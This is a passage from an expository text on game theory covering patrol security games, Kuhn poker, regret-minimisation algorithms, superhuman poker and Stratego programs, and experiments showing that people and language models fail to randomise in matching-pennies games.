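The published accounts of ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT date mostly from their early years, and there is little public information about whether the agencies still use them. The systems that rangers are known to use now collect and display data. Mongabay's *Tech alone won't stop poaching, but it's changing how rangers work* (2025) describes Kafue National Park in Zambia, where managers follow vehicles, patrols and collared animals on EarthRanger and combine the records of 49 patrol teams in SMART. The two platforms are merging, according to the Wildlife Conservation Society's *The SMART Partnership and EarthRanger Announce New Global Alliance to Transform Conservation*. Researchers have already used SMART to deliver PAWS forecasts to rangers, so the merger could make computed patrols easier to introduce.

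Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025), in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*, derive formulas for the coverage probabilities with any number of targets and guards, and warn that small errors in what the attacker observes can weaken the distinction between moving first and moving simultaneously. *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2025) examines how much of the route so far a patrol strategy should take into account when a guard has to travel between targets. Outside researchers have rarely had access to the data behind deployed systems, so *GUARD* (2025) provides realistic security games for testing their algorithms. Dilkina (2026), in *A Wrinkle in Space-Time*, maps likely hotspots at each stage of the illegal trade in pangolin scales in Cameroon, including places absent from existing records.

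## Poker programs and the difference between mixed and behavioural strategies

Poker programs are much easier to evaluate than patrol schedules because they can play hundreds of thousands of hands. In some versions of the game, a computer can also calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win from them. Poker requires several decisions in a row with some of the cards hidden, so it illustrates well how mixed and behavioural strategies differ.

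### Three-card poker

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, reduced poker to three cards, now usually called the jack, queen and king. Two players each put in one chip and draw a card. Player 1 either passes or bets one more chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 either calls by matching the bet or folds and loses the first chip. If player 1 passes, player 2 can also pass, which ends the hand, or bet, in which case player 1 must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains two chips if somebody called a bet and one otherwise.

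A game tree shows every way a game can unfold. The tree for this game starts with six possible deals, branches at each decision, and has thirty endings, five for each deal. An information set is a group of decision points that a player cannot tell apart. When player 1 holds the queen, they do not know whether player 2 has the jack or the king, so those two points belong to one information set, and player 1 must behave the same way at both. Each player has six information sets. Player 1 has one for each card at the start and one for each card after passing and facing a bet. Player 2 has one for each card after a pass and one for each card after a bet. Both players have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they knew or did earlier in the game.

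A pure strategy fixes one of two actions at each of a player's six information sets, so each player has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. (Kuhn counts 27 for player 1 because he merges those that differ only in how player 1 would answer a bet after passing with a card on which the strategy never passes.) A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of the 64, which takes 63 numbers because the last follows from the others. A behavioural strategy needs only six numbers, each giving the probability of choosing one of the two actions at an information set. With thirteen cards instead of three, each player would have 26 information sets and about 67 million pure strategies, but a behavioural strategy would need only 26 numbers.

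### Why the players bluff

Some choices are obvious. Nobody should call with the jack or fold the king. Player 1 should not open with a bet when holding the queen, because Player 2 would fold the jack and call with the king. That leaves five probabilities to find.

| Decision | Probability in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Player 1 bets first with the jack | α, which can be anything from 0 to 1/3 |
| Player 1 bets first with the king | 3α |
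| Player 1 calls with the queen after passing | α + 1/3 |
| Player 2 bets with the jack after a pass | 1/3 |
| Player 2 calls with the queen | 1/3 |

The indifference condition gives player 2's rate of bluffing. Suppose player 1 passes with the queen and player 2 bets. Player 2 holds the jack or the king with equal probability, always bets the king, and bets the jack with probability b. Folding loses 1, while calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king. Player 1 is indifferent when

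2b − 2 = −(b + 1), which gives b = 1/3

By the same argument, player 1 must open with a bet three times as often with the king as with the jack. Otherwise player 2, holding the queen, would do better by always calling or always folding.

With these strategies, player 1 loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. Kuhn attributes this disadvantage to having to act first. Player 1 can avoid bluffing by setting α to 0, but then must never open with a bet on the king either. Player 2 has to bluff, for mathematical rather than psychological reasons. If player 2 stopped betting the jack and otherwise played as in the table, player 1 could fold the queen to every bet, open with a bet on every king, and win an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Player 2's strategy of never bluffing therefore has an exploitability of 1/9 of a chip per hand.

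### Kuhn's theorem

In 1953 Kuhn proved that in any finite game with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that gives the same probability to every outcome, whatever the other players do. The converse is also true.

To turn a behavioural strategy into a mixed one, multiply. The probability of a complete plan is the product of the probabilities of the actions it prescribes. To go the other way, take each information set I and each action *a* available there, and set

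probability of *a* at I = (total probability of plans that can reach I and choose *a* there) / (total probability of plans that can reach I)

Suppose that player 1's mixed strategy for the queen is to bet first with probability 1/2, pass and then call with probability 1/4, and pass and then fold with probability 1/4. Player 1 passes with probability 1/2 and faces a bet only after passing, so the behavioural strategy calls with probability (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2.

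The theorem can discard so many numbers because most of them make no difference to play. Two of the optimal mixed strategies that Kuhn lists for player 1 both bet every king. The first chooses with probability 2/3 a plan that calls with the queen and never bluffs with the jack, and with probability 1/3 a plan that bluffs with the jack and folds the queen. The second gives equal probability to a plan that calls without bluffing, a plan that does both, and a plan that does neither. Under either strategy, player 1 bluffs with a third of jacks and calls with two thirds of queens. The strategies differ only in whether a plan that bluffs with the jack also calls with the queen, which makes no difference because player 1 never holds both cards in the same hand. Kuhn found that player 1's optimal mixed strategies fill a five-dimensional set, but the corresponding behavioural strategies can be described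 by the single number α.

### Forgetful players

The theorem fails without perfect recall. Suppose two teammates must each go through door A or door B, without communicating, while an opponent guards one of the doors. The team wins if both choose the same door and the opponent is guarding the other. If the team is treated as a single player, that player lacks perfect recall, because the second teammate to choose does not know what the first one did.

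Suppose two teammates win only if both go to whichever of two sites, A or B, is unguarded. A mixed strategy draws one plan for the whole team before play. If the teammates toss a coin in advance to decide whether both go to A or both go to B, they win half the time wherever the guard stands. In a behavioural strategy, each teammate randomises separately. If they choose A with probabilities x and y, they win with probability xy when the guard is at B and (1 − x)(1 − y) when the guard is at A. The product of these probabilities is x(1 − x) × y(1 − y), which is at most 1/16, so they cannot both exceed 1/4. An opponent who knows x and y can therefore limit the team's chance of winning to at most 1/4. Two security guards without radios could coordinate by carrying copies of the same random schedule.

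The theorem can also fail because a behavioural strategy can achieve something that no mixed strategy can. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described an absent-minded driver who must take the second motorway exit to get home but cannot remember whether he has passed the first. The exits look identical, so under a pure strategy he takes the first exit or neither, and no mixture of the two gets him home. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he gets home a quarter of the time.

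### Learning from regret

A poker player has perfect recall, so a program only needs to store a behavioural strategy. The standard way to find a good one is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007. The program repeatedly plays against itself and tracks how much better each action would have done than the strategy it used.

It is easiest to see how this works in a game with one decision per player. The regret for an action in one iteration is what the action would have earned minus what the current strategy earned. The program adds up the regrets from all the iterations so far:

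R(a) = Σₜ [vₜ(a) − vₜ]

where vₜ(a) is the value of action *a* in iteration t and vₜ is the value of the strategy used in that iteration. In the next iteration it plays each action with probability

max(R(a), 0) / Σ_b max(R(b), 0)

so that actions with larger positive regrets get more weight and actions with negative regrets get none. If no regret is positive, it plays every action equally often.

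In the two-site game, the attacker gains 3 from striking A unguarded and 1 from striking B unguarded, and the defender loses the same amount. In the first iteration both sides choose evenly. Striking A would earn the attacker 1.5, striking B would earn 0.5, and the even mix earns 1, so the attacker's regrets are +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The defender would lose 0.5 by guarding A and 1.5 by guarding B, so the defender's regrets are also +0.5 and −0.5. In the second iteration the attacker therefore always strikes A and the defender always guards it. The attacker earns nothing but would have earned 1 by striking B, so the attacker's total regrets for A and B are now both 0.5. In the third iteration the attacker chooses evenly again, while the defender keeps guarding A.

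| After iteration | Strategies used (guard A, strike A) | Defender's total regrets (A, B) | Attacker's total regrets (A, B) | Average strategies (guard A, strike A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 0.5, −3.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| 3 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, −4.5 | 0, 1 | 0.83, 0.67 |
| 10 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0.8, 0.2 |

By the tenth iteration, the average strategies are close to the equilibrium, in which the defender guards A with probability 0.75 and the attacker strikes it with probability 0.25. But the strategies used in that iteration are far from equilibrium, since the defender guards B and the attacker strikes B with certainty. The program should therefore play its average strategy rather than its latest one.

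To see why the average works, let u be the attacker's average payoff over T iterations, R₁ the attacker's largest total regret and R₂ the defender's. Against the defender's average strategy, the attacker's best site earns u + R₁/T. Against the attacker's average strategy, the defender's best choice holds the attacker to u − R₂/T. The value of the game lies between these figures, so the exploitabilities of the two average strategies add up to

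(R₁ + R₂)/T

After ten iterations the sum is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2, with 0.05 from the defender and 0.15 from the attacker. With this update rule, total regret grows no faster than the square root of T, so the sum shrinks towards zero. The argument requires a zero-sum game, because the attacker's average gain must equal the defender's average loss.

### From one decision to a whole tree

In a game tree, the program keeps separate regrets at every information set. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the program weights each payoff by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to that set, leaving out the probability of the player's own earlier choices. The regret is called counterfactual because it is calculated as though the player had been trying to reach that set.

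For example, suppose that in the first iteration of three-card poker both players choose between their two actions with equal probability, and that player 1 has passed with the queen and faces a bet. Each of the two possible deals has probability 1/6, and player 2 bets half the time, so each deal has weight 1/12. Calling wins 2 in one deal and loses 2 in the other, for a weighted total of 0. Folding loses 1 in both, for a total of −1/6. The even mix scores −1/12, so the regret is +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, and player 1 always calls in this position in the second iteration.

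The program also has to average its strategies correctly. At each information set, it weights the strategy from each iteration by the probability that the player's own choices under that strategy would lead there. The same rule converts a mixed strategy into a behavioural one. With perfect recall, a player's regret over the whole game is no greater than the sum of the positive regrets at the information sets, so it is enough to reduce the regret at each set.

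A faster version called CFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero after every iteration. In the two-site game, the defender's regret for guarding B fell to −4.5 after the third iteration and took five more iterations to become positive again. With CFR+, the defender would have shifted towards guarding B sooner.

### Cepheus, Libratus, Pluribus and DeepNash

In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta used CFR+ to nearly solve two-player limit hold'em, a form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and about 3 × 10¹⁷ states. Their program, Cepheus, had an exploitability of just under a thousandth of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. A perfect opponent could play Cepheus twelve hours a day for seventy years and still not be confident that they were ahead through skill rather than luck.

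No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount they have, which makes its game tree far too large to solve this way. Programs therefore first solve a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. During play, they work out the current situation in more detail. This second step is harder than in chess because the value of betting a king depends on how often the same player would have bet a jack, so a program cannot solve one part of the tree in isolation.

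Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's Libratus solved this problem well enough to beat four leading professionals in January 2017, winning 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands over 120,000 hands. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) puts the computation behind it at more than 15 million core-hours. Two years later, Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus played six-player no-limit hold'em against five professionals at a time and won about 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. Computing its basic strategy took eight days on a single server.

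Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of forty pieces, is larger still, with about 10⁵³⁵ possible states according to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022). DeepMind's DeepNash learned it by playing against itself, with rewards adjusted to steer learning towards an equilibrium, and did not search ahead during play. The best humans were still better than DeepNash, but Gizmodo's *DeepMind’s New AI Uses Game Theory to Trounce Humans in ‘Stratego’* reported that it won 97% of its games against other programs and 84% against strong human players.

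Of these four programs, only Cepheus has a known exploitability. For the larger games, researchers can only estimate a lower bound on exploitability, by building an opponent that searches for weaknesses. One such test for poker, local best response, appears in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026). When Viliam Lisý and Bowling introduced it in 2017, they found that several of the best programs of the time lost more to it than they would have lost by folding every hand. Those programs had beaten many opponents, so a winning record is weak evidence that a program is close to equilibrium.

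### The strongest programs of 2025 and 2026

The program Ataraxos overtook the best humans at Stratego in 2025. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, report that it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training cost only a few thousand dollars. During training, the program makes large changes to its strategy at first and smaller ones later, which keeps it from cycling between strategies as the players in the two-site game did. During play, it estimates the opponent's hidden pieces, tests moves against those estimates, and adjusts its strategy for that one decision.

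The match also tested exploitability better than most, because Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned a bonus for each win or draw. But one very good human player can still miss flaws that a computer would find.

The same methods set new records in two games where teammates have to coordinate without talking. In Hanabi all the players cooperate, and in *dou dizhu*, one of the most popular card games in China, two players team up against a third. Teammates in both games have the same difficulty as the teammates at the two doors.

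*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Obscuro scored 85% in a thousand games against the previous best program and also beat the top-ranked human. It departs from the theory in two ways. It uses a version of CFR whose average strategy provably converges, but plays the latest strategy instead of the average. It also randomises among at most three moves, and only when it calculates that doing so is safe. Limiting the randomness made it noticeably stronger.

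An even simpler method worked for Generals.io, an online war game in which both players move at once and see only the territory near their own. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that trained for seven days on four graphics processors by playing only against its current self. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Averaging helped here too, but the program averages its neural network's parameters rather than its strategies, so the convergence argument for CFR does not apply.

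### Language models at the poker table

General language models play much worse than these specialised programs but are improving quickly. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each of fourteen models play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates an equilibrium. The last two models in the table come from Li and colleagues, who used the same opponent.

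| Player | Big blinds won per hundred hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| Folding whenever it can't check | −64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Slumbot, a champion program from 2018 | −19.4 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 |
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | −5.7 |

A strong professional wins about 5 big blinds per hundred hands, so losing 16 is a lot. But the losses of OpenAI's models fell by almost 90% in less than three years, and the gap may soon close.

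Some of the losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 confused suited and unsuited hands about 2% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 once had three fours, one in its hand and two on the table, but reasoned as though it held a king and a queen and had nothing. Li and colleagues attribute much of the remaining loss to models that know the principles of good play but apply the wrong one. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* likewise found models acting against their own reasoning. Li and colleagues had poker experts write rules for different situations and gave the model only the rules relevant to its current decision.

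These figures probably understate how much a clever opponent could win. Provost and colleagues distinguish actions that an equilibrium strategy would never take from actions that it would take with a different frequency. By the indifference condition, a wrong frequency loses nothing against an opponent that sticks to its equilibrium mix. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so the models are penalised only for actions that are wrong at any frequency. GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first shared cards only with its best hands, so an observant opponent could have folded its weaker hands to those re-raises. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that language models also randomise poorly without help in much simpler games.

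*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament in which ten language models played 900,000 hands of poker against one another. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per hundred hands, and had a winning record against all nine opponents. The organisers told the models to play an equilibrium strategy by default and to depart from it when they could exploit an opponent. They also revealed both players' cards after every hand, so the ranking rewards finding other models' mistakes. Grok 4 came third mainly by winning heavily in a few match-ups, with a winning record against only three opponents. GPT-5.2's large profit does not show that it is hard to beat, since the later GPT-5.3 still lost heavily to GTO Wizard AI.

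Language models may be more useful as assistants to equilibrium programs. In *Abstraction Agent* (2026), GPT-5.5 decided which hands a solver should treat as identical in the later stages of no-limit hold'em. With 100 groups, the resulting strategy was about 62% less exploitable than one that grouped hands by expected strength, but with only 20 groups it was more exploitable than the strategy produced by the standard method. Solvers can also help language models. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) turned a solver's solutions into readable decision trees, which roughly halved the distance between the language models' action probabilities and the solver's.

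### More players and other payoffs

The minimax guarantee applies to the two-player game that Libratus played but not to the six-player game that Pluribus played. With three or more players, an equilibrium protects each player only against deviations by one player at a time. If two opponents both deviate, even by accident, a player who follows the equilibrium can end up worse off.

Even a single opponent can reduce a player's winnings without leaving equilibrium. Three-player Kuhn poker has only four cards and one round of betting, but *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) stresses that it is still hard to analyse. In 2013 Duane Szafron, Richard Gibson and Nathan Sturtevant found a family of equilibria for this game in which the second player always loses an average of 1/48 of a chip per hand. The second player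 can change one probability and shift money between the other two, at no personal cost and without breaking the equilibrium, so one of the others can play flawlessly and still earn less.

Regret minimisation also loses its guarantee when the game is not zero-sum. In the game of Chicken with D = 10, suppose two learning programs take turns standing firm while the other yields. Each wins 1 half the time and loses 1 half the time, averaging 0. Always yielding would have earned −0.5 and always standing firm −4.5, so neither program has any regret. But on average each program stands firm half the time, and two players who did that independently would go to war in 25% of their meetings, compared with 1% in the mixed equilibrium. Low regret ensures only that the programs' joint pattern of play is a loose kind of correlated equilibrium, and averaging each program's strategy separately loses the correlation.

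Pluribus won anyway, which suggests that six-player poker is easier in practice than the theory implies. Most hands come down to two players because the others fold early, and the rules forbid collusion. One shouldn't expect the same of a negotiation among several governments, where the main aim is often to form a coalition.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but finding one may take impractically long. For a two-player zero-sum game, the standard technique of linear programming finds an equilibrium in time that grows manageably with the size of the table. In the 1990s Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel extended this technique to game trees with perfect recall, so that computing time grows with the size of the tree instead of the much larger number of plans.

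No comparably fast method is known for games in general. PPAD is the class of problems that can be restated as a search for the end of a path in an enormous maze of one-way corridors, where each room has at most one entrance and one exit. You start in a room with an exit but no entrance. You can never return to a room you have visited, because that room would need a second entrance, so you must eventually reach a dead end. However, the path to it may pass through more rooms than any computer could visit.

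In 2005 and 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved that this holds even for games with only two players. A fast method for finding an equilibrium would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class PPAD, including finding the fixed points on which Nash's proof relies. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

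The result weakens the argument that intelligent players will reach an equilibrium by thinking hard enough, because in a large enough game even a very intelligent player might not have time to find one. But it concerns only the hardest games of each size. Many large games are easier, and small tables can still be solved by hand.

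## People and language models playing matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, the other wins if they differ, and in equilibrium both choose each side half the time. The game is so simple that a lack of computing time can't explain a poor choice. Making one prize bigger creates a good test of whether players mix for the reason the theory gives, because the bigger prize should change the behaviour of the player who can't win it.

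*Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) reported how University of Virginia students played such a game for money. Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right. Row wants the outcomes Top-Left and Bottom-Right, and Column wants the other two. The table lists Row's payoff first. The smaller prize is u, and the multiplier k affects only Row's prize for Top-Left.

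| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | ku, u | u, 2u |
| **Row plays Bottom** | u, 2u | 2u, u |

Let Row play Top with probability p. Left earns Column pu + 2(1 − p)u on average, and Right earns 2pu + (1 − p)u. Column is indifferent when

p + 2(1 − p) = 2p + (1 − p), which gives p = 1/2

Now let Column play Left with probability q. Top earns Row qku + (1 − q)u, and Bottom earns qu + 2(1 − q)u. Row is indifferent when

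qk + (1 − q) = q + 2(1 − q), which gives q = 1/k

Column's payoffs don't depend on k, Row's prize for Top-Left, so Row should play Top half the time however large k is. As k grows, Column should play Left less often.

Goeree and Holt set u at 40 cents and tried three values of the special prize, with 25 students in each role. Each student made one choice in each game they played.

| Row's prize for Top-Left | Top, equilibrium | Top, students | Left, equilibrium | Left, students |
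|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents (k = 2) | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| $3.20 (k = 8) | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents (k = 1.1) | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Row players responded to their own payoffs, much as the inspectors and thieves did in Rauhut's experiments. Goeree and Holt concluded that the equilibrium predicts well in the symmetric version only by coincidence. Attitudes to risk can't explain the result for Row. Column receives either 40 or 80 cents, so Column is indifferent only when Row plays p = 1/2, whatever Column's attitude to risk.

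Still, the Row players' choice of Top was reasonable. At k = 8, Top is the better choice if Column plays Left more than 12.5% of the time, and four of the 25 Column players (16%) did. Top therefore earned 85 cents on average and Bottom 74. Had one fewer Column player chosen Left, Bottom would have been better. The best reply for Column was to play Right every time, because nearly all Row players chose Top. Against them, Right earned 78 cents on average and Left only 42, even though the 16% who played Left was close to the equilibrium rate of 12.5%.

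The effect persists as players gain experience. Goeree and Holt cite experiments by Jack Ochs in which Row players still favoured Top after as many as 50 rounds, and their own ten-round versions gave similar but less dramatic results.

### Cards, tennis and penalty kicks

Barry O'Neill designed the best-known laboratory test of mixed strategies in 1987. Two players each pick an Ace, Two, Three or Joker. Player 1 wins if both pick the Joker or if they pick two different number cards, and player 2 wins otherwise. If player 2 picks the Joker with probability x and the number cards equally often, player 1 wins with probability x by picking the Joker and 2(1 − x)/3 by picking any number card. The two probabilities are equal at x = 2/5. The same calculation for player 2 gives the same answer, so both should pick the Joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time.

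Twenty-five pairs of students played 105 rounds each, and the winner of each round got a nickel. On average, players in the first role picked the Joker 36% of the time and players in the second role 43%, which is close to equilibrium, but individual rates ranged from 16% to 72%. *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* (Brown and Rosenthal, 1990) re-examined the data and found that students' choices depended on their own earlier choices and, for several of them, on their opponents' earlier moves. The students did not get closer to equilibrium with practice.

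Professional athletes come closer to equilibrium play. A tennis server chooses a side and the receiver tries to guess it. The indifference condition implies that the server should win equally often on both sides. Walker and Wooders tested this in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), using about 3,000 first serves from ten important men's matches. Servers won 64% of points when serving to the left and 65% when serving to the right. Walker and Wooders then divided the serves into 40 groups by match, server and the side of the court the serve was hit from. The two win rates differed significantly in only one group, while chance alone would produce about two. The same test on O'Neill's data found significant differences for 10 of the 50 students, while chance would produce two or three.

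However, the tennis players did not randomise perfectly. They switched sides too often, as people usually do when they try to be random. Equal win rates can therefore occur even when the serves follow a pattern that an attentive receiver could use.

A sample of three thousand serves can also miss many departures from the theory. In *Nash at Wimbledon*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2016) repeated the test with nearly 500,000 serves from 3,172 matches. Men's win rates still fitted the theory. Women's fitted it less closely overall, but fitted well when the receiver was one of the higher-ranked players. Their explanation is that opponents punish mistakes more heavily in men's tennis because the serve decides more points. Both men and women switched serve direction too often, though higher-ranked men did so less.

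Studies of penalty kicks support the same conclusion, with less data. Gauriot and colleagues summarise two. In 2002 Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose examined 459 kicks in the French and Italian leagues and found the broad patterns equilibrium predicts, such as kickers aiming for the centre more often than goalkeepers stay there. In 2003 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta examined 1,417 kicks and found that only 2 of 22 regular kickers scored at significantly different rates when kicking left and right. But a kicker rarely meets the same goalkeeper twice, so Palacios-Huerta had to treat kicks against different goalkeepers as one game.

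It is unclear whether this skill carries over to other games. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that professional footballers also played equilibrium strategies in abstract games. Another group could not replicate the result, and Wooders argued that the original data didn't support it.

### Six language models in the same game

In *Do Language Models Mix?* (November 2026), Joshua Foster, an economist at Western University in Canada, gave Goeree and Holt's game to six language models. Three were commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash), and three were models whose weights anyone can download (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). None of the commercial models was its maker's most capable, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems.

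Each prompt described a single simultaneous choice against "another participant", listed what both would earn, and labelled the actions with letters such as J and F, without mentioning equilibrium or randomising. Each decision took place in a new conversation. Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8, put each model in both roles, and wrote twelve versions of every prompt so that each action appeared equally often with each letter and in each position in the list. Foster ran each version ten times on a commercial model and forty times on a downloadable model.

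At k = 8, with the models reasoning before they answered, the results were as follows.

| Player | Top as Row | Left as Column |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% |
| Goeree and Holt's students | 96% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 46.9% |

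As Row, the models' choices look very similar to the students'. But when nearly all the students in a group choose Top, those choices come from different people, while each model's choices are repeated answers from the same model. At k = 4 and k = 8, Gemma chose Top in all forty replies to 65 of its 72 Row prompts.

In the symmetric game (k = 2), all six models chose Top close to half the time, as in equilibrium, because Foster listed Top first in half the prompts. As Row, Gemma chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies, and the other five models did so almost every time. An experimenter who always listed Top first would have concluded that the models always play Top. Nemotron's 46.9% as Column is mostly the same effect, since it chose the first-listed action in 95.5% of its Column replies.

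Mathematical mistakes don't explain the failure. Foster read a sample of replies from the games with k = 4 and k = 8. All 16 from Gemma, all 12 from Qwen and all 20 from Haiku worked through the equilibrium mix, nearly always correctly, and then settled on one action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

Haiku's stated reasons for its final choice as Column varied. Sometimes it chose Right because Right has the larger equilibrium probability, which is a poor reason because Column is indifferent between Left and Right in equilibrium. At other times it noted the tie and chose Left because Left could give the two players more money in total. Haiku's 16.7% therefore comes from following different arguments at different times, a little like Harsanyi's account of mixing.

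As Row, Gemini predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would play Top for the large payoff, so it always played Right at k = 4 and k = 8. These predictions can't both be right when Gemini plays a copy of itself. In one version of the game, summaries of Gemini's reasoning named Goeree and Holt in up to 42% of its replies as Row, so at least one model recognized the famous experiment. Some of the resemblance to students may come from training text that describes how the students played.

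### Choosing a mix and carrying it out

A player can fail to play a mixed equilibrium by choosing the wrong probabilities or by failing to act on the right ones. Foster tested for the second failure alone by removing the opponent and the prizes and telling the models to choose one letter with a stated probability, using nine values from 1/100 to 99/100.

Without help, none of the models could choose between two letters with the probabilities they were given. When the two probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen chose the more likely letter every time. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, but following the instructions would have produced about 166. People given a similar task tend to match the probabilities.

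Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, had found the same thing in eight earlier models. When asked to answer "1" 49% of the time and "0" otherwise, the models almost always answered "0". A one-point difference in the stated probability overrode even a strong preference for a word. In a genetics problem, the models had to derive that they should assign a fragment to gene A 40% of the time. They derived the figure but then almost never chose A.

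Language models produce text by random sampling, yet they can't reliably randomise their choices. A model that answers at once could mix perfectly if it gave the two letters the right probabilities, but nothing in its training requires that. When a model reasons first, most of the randomness goes into the wording of its argument, and the final letter is nearly certain once the argument reaches a conclusion. This fits Foster's finding that reasoning raised Qwen's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more variable, helps little because it pushes choices towards 50-50, which is wrong whenever the target is something else.

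The models made a different error when they could see their earlier choices. Foster had them make ten decisions in a row under this condition. With a target of one half, five of the six models came close to the right total by switching letters 80–99% of the time, so an opponent who always predicted a switch would be right equally often. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas fair coin flips would do that in about 12 of 48. Tennis players also switch too often when serving, but less regularly than this.

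Yang and Zhang saw a similar pattern when they asked models for several decisions in one reply. The models chose the likelier option first, then tried to correct the overall proportions with their later choices.

A random-number tool fixes this step almost completely. Foster gave each model a tool that returned a number between 0 and 1 and left the use of that number up to the model. In the stated-probability task, the models called the tool nearly every time and usually chose the named letter if the number fell below the stated probability. Their average errors fell to between 0.9 and 3 percentage points, about what sampling error alone would produce.

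The game was harder because the models had to decide for themselves to randomise. The table shows their behaviour at k = 8 with the tool available. The last two columns show how much more than the equilibrium payoff an informed opponent could earn, averaged over both roles and all values of k.

| Model | Requests a number | Top as Row | Left as Column | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
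|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 55.0% | 10.6% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 58.3% | 15.6% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 78.1% | 0.3% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 2% | 99.0% | 9.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 | 56% | 73.7% | 8.5% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 93% | 52.8% | 30.6% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

Gemma nearly always used the tool at k = 2, where it had no reason to prefer either action, but almost never used it once the big prize gave it a reason to prefer one. Nemotron used the tool but often with the wrong probabilities, playing Left 30.6% of the time instead of 12.5%. Haiku used the tool and chose the right probabilities. The gains of 4–14% against Gemini, Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron are statistically distinguishable from zero. The gains against Haiku and Luna are not, though with so few replies, the gain against Luna could be as high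 as 9%.

Row can exploit some of Column's mistakes much more than others. At k = 8, Row earns 1.875u in equilibrium and can get only slightly more, 2u, against a Column player who always plays Right, but 8u against one who always plays Left. Without the tool, Nemotron played Left in most replies to prompts that listed Left first, which helps explain why it was so much more exploitable than the rest.

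The person the model is playing for can also lose more than the opponent gains, because the game isn't zero-sum. If a model playing Row always chooses Top at k = 8, an opponent who always replies with Right earns 2u instead of the equilibrium 1.5u, a gain of a third. Row's earnings fall from 1.875u to u, a loss of nearly half.

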